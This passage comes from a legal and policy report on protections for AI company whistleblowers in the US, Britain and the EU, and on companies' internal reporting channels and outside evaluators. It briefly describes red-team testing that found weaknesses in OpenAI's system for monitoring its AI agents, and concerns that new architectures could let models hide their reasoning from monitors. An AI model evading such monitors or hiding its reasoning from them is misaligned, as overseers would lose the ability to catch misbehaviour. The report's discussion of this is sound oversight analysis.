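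Luskin proposes a different addition, which would protect employees who report that a company has broken its own internal safety rules. Her example is the rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni in 2024. California's SB 53 already does part of this, but only for the plans that large developers have to publish. Extending it to every internal rule could backfire, because a company with strict rules would expose itself to more complaints than one with hardly any.

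### Objections to wider protection

Bullock and Arnold argue that Grassley's bill would require no tests, licences or paperwork, and that a company could comply simply by not retaliating. They are responding to business groups, which often object that whistleblower laws burden companies. They also note that some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation reacted favourably to an earlier version of SB 53. Grassley makes a similar case in his office's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, where he calls the government "a referee within the free enterprise system".

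The law places a small burden on employers. An employee who expects to be dismissed could file a report to make the company hesitate. Under California's presumption, a manager who had planned for months to dismiss a poor performer might have to justify the decision in court if he acted within 90 days of the report. Good records can protect an honest employer, but a small company may prefer to settle.

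Trade secrets are a more serious concern, and the remedy is to limit who may receive them. Wilson and colleagues argue that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets, and that a regulator can read a secret without passing it to a competitor. These are good reasons to protect reports to officials, but much weaker reasons to protect a researcher who sends the same file to a newspaper. None of the federal or state whistleblower laws discussed here would clearly protect that researcher.

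A broader definition of danger would also bring in more mistaken reports. Some people would report a frightening test result without knowing that colleagues had already fixed the problem. A capable agency could identify these mistakes by asking the company a few questions, but LawAI doubts that the agencies receiving reports under SB 53 have the necessary expertise. It adds that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The law could therefore protect a researcher who reports a lawful danger to an official with no power to act on it.

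## What protection do Britain and the European Union give?

Since 1999, a general employment law in Britain has protected some warnings about activities that are dangerous but legal. The law doesn't mention AI. The European Union mostly protects reports of lawbreaking, which since August 2026 have included reports of breaches of its AI Act. British law matters most to staff at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, while EU law matters most to people who work in American companies' offices in Dublin and other EU cities.

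### What a British worker can report

Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 after a series of scandals and disasters in which staff had often known about serious problems but were afraid to speak. It added whistleblower protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. They cover "workers", a term that includes agency staff and many consultants as well as employees, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A worker can report information that tends to show any of the following:

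- a crime;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment, which CIPD's *Sexual harassment and protection from harassment* says joined the list in April 2026;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of these things and that disclosing it is in the public interest. She can be wrong about the facts or the law if she has objective grounds for her belief, but a rumour isn't enough.

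Suppose a researcher in London finds that her company's newly released model will explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who gets past its weak safeguards. Britain has no statute on frontier models, so the release may be legal. She can still report a danger to health or safety, without having to show, as she might under California's SB 53, that more than 50 people might be killed or injured.

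Her position is weaker if the danger lies in the future. Lewis Silkin explains that a future failure counts as "likely" only if it is more probable than not. Few researchers would call a catastrophe that probable, even if they think a 5% chance of one is intolerable. But the test in the Act is whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, not whether anyone is likely to be hurt. A bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing endangers the people who cross it today, and she could make the same argument about a model that is already in use. The argument is harder to make about a model that the company hasn't trained yet. It is uncertain how a tribunal would treat either case.

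The Act also covers failures outside Britain and breaches of foreign law. A DeepMind researcher in London could therefore tell her manager that a model violates the EU's AI Act, or that colleagues in California are ignoring a safety plan required by SB 53. If the company punished her for it, she could rely on British law.

A worker loses protection if she commits a crime by making the disclosure, which could happen if she reveals classified details of military work. The Act also doesn't protect everything a worker does to gather evidence. Lewis Silkin describes an employee who hacked into a computer system to prove his security concerns were justified. He had no protection for the hacking because it was not part of his "disclosure".

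### Who can hear the warning

British law makes it easiest for a worker to report concerns to her employer. Using an outside channel that the employer has authorised, such as a hotline run by another firm, is treated the same as telling a manager. She can also tell a lawyer while seeking legal advice.

The worker can next turn to "prescribed persons", bodies that the government has named to receive reports on particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that the problem falls within the body's remit and that her allegations are substantially true. The November 2025 edition of the government's list, *Whistleblowing*, had no category for AI, and its cyber category contained only the energy regulator Ofgem and the energy secretary. The Health and Safety Executive was perhaps the closest match for the London researcher, because its remit includes dangers to the public from people's work.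 She would be protected if she reasonably believed that this covered her model, even if the Executive later disagreed. But an agency used to dealing with factories and building sites may not know how to handle her report. She could also go to her member of Parliament, who can question ministers but can't order a company to withdraw a model.

The update history of *Whistleblowing* shows that the government added new bodies and changed the remits of others on 2 June 2026, so we can't tell from the older list whether an AI body is now prescribed. This matters most for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. If the institute isn't prescribed, a worker who goes to it without her employer's permission must meet the same conditions as one who goes to a newspaper, though a tribunal would probably find it more reasonable to tell the institute than a newspaper.

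To be protected when she tells the press, a worker must reasonably believe that her allegations are substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions:

- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports internally or to a prescribed person;
- no prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to hide or destroy the evidence if she reports internally;
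- she has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

The London researcher meets the last condition if she emailed her manager about the nerve agent. A tribunal would then consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing, what the company had done about it and whether she had followed its reporting procedure. She has a good case if the company ignored her for a month and the model is still public, but a poor one if the company fixed the safeguards within two days. Giving the newspaper the instructions for the nerve agent would be very hard to defend.

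She doesn't have to meet the three further conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious". The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, notes that the law doesn't define this phrase and leaves tribunals to decide case by case. A model that gives out instructions for a chemical weapon may well qualify, but she won't know until she has risked her job. Lewis Silkin warns that the law will rarely protect workers who go directly to the press.

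### If the company retaliates

An employee dismissed for making a protected disclosure can claim unfair dismissal even if she started the job last week. Compensation has no upper limit, which is important because an AI researcher's lost pay and equity could be worth millions. If she acted in bad faith, a tribunal can reduce the compensation by up to 25%, but she can still win the claim.

The law also forbids lesser punishments, such as giving her a bad appraisal or refusing her a reference after she leaves. If colleagues shun her because of her report, the company can be liable even if it didn't know, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent this.

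She has to act quickly. The usual deadline for a claim is three months, according to Lewis Silkin, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for extending it to six. If she is dismissed, she has seven days to ask for "interim relief", an order that keeps her salary coming until the tribunal decides the case. To get it, she has to show that her claim has a good prospect of success. Employees rarely apply, perhaps because a week is little time to find a lawyer and gather the evidence.

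British law also offers some protection from a lawsuit over confidentiality. Sopher + Co's *Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy* describes an appeal in which an employer relied on a rule that normally shields people from liability for what they do in court proceedings. The court held that the whistleblower protections override this rule, because otherwise an employer could punish a whistleblower by suing. A company that sues a researcher over a disclosure may therefore have to compensate her for the lawsuit, if she can show that the disclosure was protected.

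### A lifetime ban on criticism

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. The section covers settlements as well as employment contracts, and it applies to the clause that barred some DeepMind staff for life from criticising Google, whether or not that clause mentions an exemption. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a disclosure can be protected even if the worker makes it after leaving the job.

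Section 43J cancels the ban only "in so far as" it would stop a protected disclosure. A court would have to deal with the rest under other rules. A judge might well refuse to enforce a lifelong ban on free-speech grounds, but a former employee who relied on this would be taking a risk.

Much of what people want to say about an AI company falls into that remainder. IBTimes UK reports that Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military work, citing Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government, and a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. The belief that such contracts are immoral is an opinion, which doesn't by itself tend to show a crime or a danger. Evidence that a particular system had helped its users commit war crimes would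 be information about a criminal offence, even if the offence took place abroad.

The table applies section 43J to a former researcher who signed a lifetime ban and now speaks to a newspaper.

| What she says | Does section 43J protect her from the ban? |
|---|---|
| The model gives out weapons instructions, and managers ignored her report | Probably, if it was reasonable to go public |
| The company hid a dangerous test result from a regulator | Probably, on the same condition |
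| A military customer used the system to commit war crimes, and she has evidence | Possibly, unless making the disclosure is itself a crime |
| The company shouldn't sell AI to armies | Probably not |
| The company cares more about profit than safety | Probably not, unless she gives facts that show a danger |

Calling a complaint a protected disclosure doesn't help if its content doesn't qualify. Andreas Kirsch said he had raised the DeepMind clause in a formal protected disclosure before publishing the clause. A tribunal would have to ask what failure his information tended to show. An unenforceable clause isn't obviously a breach of a legal obligation, though he could argue that it helped to conceal other failures.

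Unlike the SEC's Rule 21F-17, section 43J sets no penalty for writing an overbroad clause. A British employer can leave out the exemption for protected disclosures and hope that its staff don't know the law. Lewis Silkin calls it good practice to state the exemption, but the Act doesn't require it.

### Reform in Britain

Critics have wanted a stronger system for years. Their main complaint, as summarised in VinciWorks' *Protected whistleblowing disclosures*, is that the law compensates workers after they have suffered and does little to investigate the wrongdoing itself. A bill introduced in December 2024 would have set up an Office of the Whistleblower. Its supporters later tried to add the office to the government's employment bill. The wording published in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025) would have given ministers a year to create the office, which would have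 protected whistleblowers and set minimum standards.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law with much less in it. Doyle Clayton's *Employment Law Guide 2026* (2026) describes its whistleblowing changes as "fairly limited in scope", although the government had promised in its manifesto to strengthen protection. The main change added sexual harassment to the list of reportable failures. The Act will also void agreements that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gives 2027 as the expected start date for that rule and says it won't apply to existing agreements. The rule doesn't cover gagging clauses about safety, though it could have been a model for banning them.

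In July 2025 the government published a review of whistleblowing law that reported suggestions for a central whistleblowing body and American-style rewards. BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review* says ministers are unlikely to act on it soon. A central body with technical staff could help AI researchers a great deal, because they would no longer have to guess whether a dangerous model was a matter for the Health and Safety Executive.

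### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The EU adopted Directive 2019/1937 to give whistleblowers a minimum level of protection in every member state. A directive works through national laws, and by July 2025 all of them had passed one. But these laws differ, and the European Commission found in 2024 that several still had gaps, according to a guide by Santeri Koivula and Karl Koch. Koivula works with the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and Koch founded AIWI.

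The Directive protects almost anyone who learns about a breach through work, including employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees and volunteers. An unpaid tester who gets access to a model through work could therefore be protected under the Directive but not under Grassley's bill in the United States. The Directive also protects the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

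Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can instead report directly to a public authority, or use both channels at once. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in exceptional cases.

A whistleblower can tell the press and keep her protection in several situations:

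- she has already reported to an authority, and it hasn't taken appropriate action within the time limit;
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- she has reason to think that going to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

These conditions are a little more predictable than the British ones, because three months is a fixed period, whereas a researcher can't know in advance what a tribunal will find reasonable. Koivula and Koch warn that member states have applied the conditions differently and that many people still regard going public as a last resort.

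If an employer dismisses or demotes someone after a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. A researcher who loses her job three weeks after contacting a regulator doesn't have to find an email showing that the report was the reason. The company has to produce its evidence first. California has a similar presumption, but it is limited to 90 days.

Article 21 of the Directive also protects whistleblowers from lawsuits. A person who reports through the proper channels is not liable for breaking a confidentiality duty if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. She can reveal a trade secret on the same terms. Because she must reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary, she should send only what the authority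 needs. If one page of test results proves the breach, she may not be protected for attaching the model's training code.

Article 24 bars any contract from waiving these rights. National laws implement this differently. In Ireland, the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014) voids any contract term that prohibits or restricts protected disclosures or stops a worker from suing under the Act.

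The Directive has a serious weakness for AI researchers because it covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, data protection and network security. It also covers attempts to get around the purpose of a rule, but not dangers that break no rule. It mostly excludes matters of national security. Member states can go further, and Ireland's Act does so by protecting reports of danger to health or safety in almost the same words as Britain's.

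### Article 87 of the AI Act

Under Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act was protected only if the breach also broke a rule the Directive already covered, such as one on privacy.

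The change turns some dangers into reportable breaches. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A researcher in Dublin who discovers the nerve-agent problem can say that her company has failed to reduce a systemic risk. She doesn't need to find a broken promise in its published safety plan, which an employee in California would often have to do.

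She may have more trouble with a model that the company uses only internally. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks that come solely from internal deployment. The AI Act also excludes models developed and used only for scientific research, and that exclusion remains in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law marked with its latest changes. EU protection may therefore be least certain for the unreleased models that alarmed the employees who spoke to Axios.

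The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, appears to have left Article 87 unchanged. But it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Until those duties apply, a company can't breach them, so employees have less to report. The delay matters less to researchers at frontier developers, who would mostly rely on the separate duties for general-purpose models.

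Some countries' whistleblower laws list the EU rules they cover, and those lists may not yet include the AI Act. Koivula and Koch expected such delays, and when they wrote their guide, Ireland had not chosen an authority to receive reports about AI. A researcher should ask a local lawyer whether national law covers the AI Act before relying on Article 87.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to submit reports and supporting documents in any EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions through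 a secure inbox. Investigators often have to drop anonymous tips because they can't question the sender, a problem the inbox solves. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

The company may still guess who reported a test result that few people saw. Koivula and Koch also expect a report to a national authority, which can pass it on to the EU, to give the strongest legal protection. CADE describes a separate complaint tool that people without a professional connection can use, but it doesn't give them a whistleblower's protection.

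### What a researcher in California gains

The AI Act applies to companies that sell models in Europe, wherever they train them. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore use the AI Office's tool to report that her employer has broken Article 55, and the office has a reason to investigate. American federal law mostly doesn't offer her a regulator with specific duties to enforce.

She probably gains no protection for her job. Koivula and Koch explain that EU law protects a worker only if it governs the working relationship. An American who works in California under an Irish contract could be covered, but one with an ordinary Californian contract isn't, and citizenship makes no difference. California's own whistleblower law covers reports about breaches of American federal, state and local rules, so it may not protect a report about EU law. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't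 mention foreign regulators either. If the company identified her, it might be able to dismiss her and sue her over the documents she sent.

Her colleague in Dublin could send the same documents with much less risk. The San Francisco researcher would be safer if the facts also showed a breach of SB 53, because she could then report them to California's Attorney General under a law that protects her.

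### Britain and the EU compared

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Danger without lawbreaking | Covered if the worker reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is, or is likely to be, endangered | Not covered by the Directive, though some national laws cover it; the AI Act turns some dangers into breaches |
| Disclosure to the press | Protected if it is reasonable and the worker first reported elsewhere, had good reason not to, or revealed an exceptionally serious failure | Protected if an authority failed to act in time, the danger is imminent, or an official report would be risky or useless |
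| Silencing terms | Void as far as they block a protected disclosure | Can't waive the Directive's rights; no liability for a disclosure that was necessary to reveal a breach |

British law suits a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous even though it breaks no law, provided she can point to a present danger, not just a remote possibility. A researcher who can name the rule her company has broken is better served by EU law, which gives her a clearer timetable for going public and requires the company to justify any punishment. Neither system protects a former employee who only wants to say, based on public facts, that her old company is behaving badly.

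## Can a researcher rely on the company's own channels and outside evaluators?

### What employees asked for

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, asked AI companies to make it safe for staff to raise concerns about risk (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Of the five current employees who signed, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

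The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and know far more than outsiders about what their models can do. The companies had only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that might be ignoring the problem. They asked companies to accept four principles:

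1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Vox had published OpenAI's exit papers two weeks earlier, so the signatories knew how effective that threat could be.
2. A company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Some signatories feared retaliation, and they didn't think a company's own governance could withstand the financial pressure.
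3. A company will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets. The public otherwise depends on what companies volunteer.
4. A company won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories wanted this last resort because whistleblower laws mostly don't cover dangers that are legal.

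The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. A company could therefore remove much of the case for leaks by building a good channel. It is hard to tell when that channel has failed, because a company may consider a warning carefully and reject it for good reasons, and the employee may still feel that nobody listened. The letter gives no test for distinguishing such a case from a real failure.

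OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to AIWI, she pointed to the company's Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened that April, and to a new safety committee of the board. Google didn't respond to the press. The hotline met part of the second principle, but reports went to OpenAI's own staff, not to a regulator or an independent organisation. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle. In a January statement, OpenAI (2026) maintained that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, because its technology affects national security.

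### The policies companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time only OpenAI had done so, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, describes a minimum standard of publishing the policy and a higher standard of also publishing how many reports the company received, what it did about them, and how many of the people who made them later left.

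AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. The chip equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken publish theirs, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The AI companies have said little in response. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why its policy was private, xAI replied that it applied only to xAI employees. But someone deciding whether to join xAI might also want to read it. The Information reported that one company, which it didn't name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

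Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one the next month. The table compares the two companies with the other three large American developers. AIWI found in late January 2026 that those three had still not published their policies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published? | Yes; revised January 2026 | Partly; revised March 2026 | No, as of January 2026 |
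| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents and contractors; in the EU, also former employees and others | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and evaluators | xAI mentions only employees; no full terms from the others |
| What they may report | Lawbreaking, breaches of company policy, and any good-faith AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover the rest | No full terms published |
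| Anonymity | Hotline that allows two-way messages | Reporting tool from an outside firm, NAVEX | xAI promises it; no full terms from the others |
| Who investigates | Compliance, HR, legal or security staff for misconduct; Compliance and technical experts review safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | No full terms published |
| Appeal to the board | None, though Compliance may refer a safety concern to a board committee | AIWI describes none | No full terms published |
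| Honest mistakes | Protected if the belief was reasonable | Promises no retaliation for reporting suspected breaches | xAI promises no retaliation; no full terms from the others |
| Statistics | None | None published regularly, but promises monitoring and outside reviews | None |

A company without a published policy may still have a good channel, and California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to keep an anonymous channel since January. But outsiders can't check how the channel works, and employees may not know it exists.

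OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than most whistleblower laws because it lets employees report dangers that break no rule, such as weak safeguards, gaps in testing, or an emerging risk from a new capability. The next steps depend on how OpenAI classifies the report. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, and assigns an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people. The employee should normally get an update within 30 days. In some cases OpenAI also checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

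OpenAI reviews safety concerns, but it expressly says that this review is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team and technical experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The process is therefore better at catching dangers that leaders missed than dangers they chose to accept. For example, if an engineer reports that a new model's safeguards are too weak, but the executives who approved the launch had already seen the same test results, Compliance can close the matter because informed people made the decision, even if the engineer is right.

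OpenAI's reason is that safety questions need a lot of context and people disagree about them in good faith. A compliance officer who overruled a technical committee might well make a worse decision. But the two categories overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing models and adding safeguards, as a safety concern, and intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who has evidence that someone deliberately skipped a required test should probably call the violation "intentional", because that could get her a real investigation.

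AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, judges that OpenAI has at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It finds no appeal process, no clear independence from executives, and no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may send these updates without mentioning them in the policy. It also notes that OpenAI lets everyone use the anonymous line, whereas SB 53 requires one only for certain safety staff.

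Anthropic's published policy is much narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how Anthropic will assess and control the risks of its models. Anthropic can change the RSP, and did so extensively in February 2026, so an employee can use this policy only to report dangerous conduct that the current version forbids. Anthropic's other policies may cover the rest, but they aren't public. Anthropic says the March 2026 revision added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help someone who is unsure and doesn't want to accuse a colleague.

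### Do staff know and trust the channels?

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and concluded that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that they felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures directly. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training, which would give a worried employee a reason to skip it.

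These are useful warnings, but AIWI published no sample size, response rate or breakdown by company. People with bad experiences may also be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. The companies could easily survey all their employees anonymously and publish the results, which would show how common the distrust is.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses two other kinds of evidence: companies' answers to a questionnaire and public reports of disputes. The answers go out of date quickly. In the survey published in November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Anthropic described its whistleblowing policy as non-public, but it published part of the policy a few weeks later. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

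The Future of Life Institute found no new whistleblower or retaliation cases at OpenAI or Anthropic between the summer 2025 edition of its index and the next one. At xAI, it recorded a leak by anonymous insiders who objected to a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train the Grok model. At Meta, it noted the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. A British member of Parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging the company. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

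A lack of publicly recorded cases can mean either that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak. DeepSeek and Z.ai also had none, but few people would conclude that they have the healthiest reporting cultures in the industry.

### When a company investigates itself

When a company judges a complaint about its own conduct, a finding against itself could delay a product or support a lawsuit. The people who handle the complaint depend on the company for their pay and promotion. In December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. He understands the models very well, but he has a large personal interest in the company's success.

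Company lawyers have a further conflict because their duty is to the company, not the employee. A researcher who tells a company lawyer about a danger may think she has reported it to someone neutral, but the lawyer may start preparing a defence against her. AIWI also warns that OpenAI hasn't ruled out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report. A researcher who later sued for retaliation might therefore be unable to see what managers and lawyers had said about her.

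The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites two figures that seem to support this. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, but so had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

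These figures don't show how risky an internal report is, because nobody counted the employees who reported a problem, saw their manager fix it and never contacted the SEC. An employer also can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so most victims of retaliation will be internal reporters. Following the advice could also leave an employee unprotected in New York, where they must usually tell a supervisor before the law protects a report to a public body.

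Internal channels also have advantages. A manager can stop a test the same afternoon, and a colleague may know that the problem has already been solved. Internal reporting may also benefit companies. A 2020 George Washington University study, which AIWI cites, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. This suggests that a high number of reports isn't a bad sign, though it is only an association, and perhaps well-run companies both receive more reports and have less legal trouble.

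Independent recipients can reduce the conflict of interest. An outside hotline operator can keep the reporter's name from the company, though it still passes the report to the company to investigate. An outside investigative firm doesn't work for the executive under suspicion, but it may hope the company will hire it again. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem for outside reviews of its risk reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

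An audit can show whether a channel works in practice, though even a thorough one can't make a company act on a warning. Suppose 12 people at a company reported safety concerns last year and 5 of them have since left, while only 10% of all staff left in the same period. An auditor would expect about one of the 12 to have left, so five departures would be a reason to check for retaliation. The five may have left because they were worried about the technology, so the auditor would have to ask them.

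A researcher can also get advice before she reports anything. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask questions of independent experts they help choose. The questions must not contain confidential information, which may be hard to avoid if the concern is about one unusual result from an unreleased model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the companies began to promise something closer to the independent organisation requested in the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

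Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms in more detail. Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, communications protected by legal privilege, and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified.

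These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier don't need approval but see less than METR does. An employee who talks to an evaluator should know its tier, because Anthropic could stop a lowest-tier evaluator from publishing what she said.

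Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an authority with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything and needs the company's consent to stay. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators were already worried that AI companies could influence reviews by controlling publication and access.

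The first results show how much a company can still keep from the public. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators reported that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this assessment, which sounds broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier.

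METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. In its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found the company's redactions justified on balance. But much of the hidden evidence in November had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment on the points where experts might disagree.

OpenAI's pilot was smaller. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story. The pair came to test one system, so an employee with a different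 concern couldn't assume the evaluators were allowed to hear it.

Model architecture is the most important information that Anthropic withholds from outside evaluators. The company says such details have a high risk of leaking, and sharing them with any outside organisation adds some risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. But the architecture may be what worries a researcher. Current models write out much of their reasoning, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour, and some researchers fear that new designs will let models do more of their reasoning where people can't see it.

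Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds that monitors catch 60% of planted violations in the old model but only 30% in a new one, and knows that a change in architecture caused the drop. Under the announced terms, she can probably give METR the two percentages, since they describe a test result, but she can't explain the design. METR could then run its own tests and publish a warning, but it might not be able to tell whether a small fix would solve the problem or Anthropic would have to abandon the design.

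### Before talking to an evaluator

A company's decision to invite an evaluator doesn't give every employee permission to tell the evaluator everything, and permission to discuss a subject may not cover every channel. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after contact with an outside evaluator, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. One of them said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a particular proposal with the evaluator. OpenAI said Signal, the messaging app the researchers had used, wasn't an approved channel.

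An employee needs answers to several questions before the conversation:

- **What may she share?** Permission to discuss test results may not cover the code behind them, the model's architecture or an internal argument about the launch.
- **With whom?** Anthropic has given access to six people from METR. Another METR employee, or a contractor who helps with one project, may not be covered.
- **Who gave permission?** A team leader may support the conversation but lack the authority to release confidential information. The employee should find out who manages the evaluator's contract and ask that person.
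- **Over which channel?** She should ask about personal phones, private email and disappearing messages in particular, because OpenAI's policy lists the use of unapproved channels as misconduct.
- **What will the evaluator do with it?** The evaluator may have to show a draft to the company, and a detail in the draft could reveal who supplied it.
- **Is the permission in writing?** An email that allows her to discuss the June monitoring results with two named evaluators on the company's Slack would answer most of these questions. A friendly remark in a corridor is hard to prove after the manager has left or changed his mind.

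The approved channel is often the least private one, because a company can normally read messages on its own laptops and Slack. An employee who follows the rules may therefore expose herself to the managers she is worried about, but if she moves the conversation to her own phone, she gives the company a reason to dismiss her. Companies could solve this by letting outside evaluators interview staff confidentially on agreed subjects, without telling the company who raised which concern. The company would still control which secrets were shared outside it.

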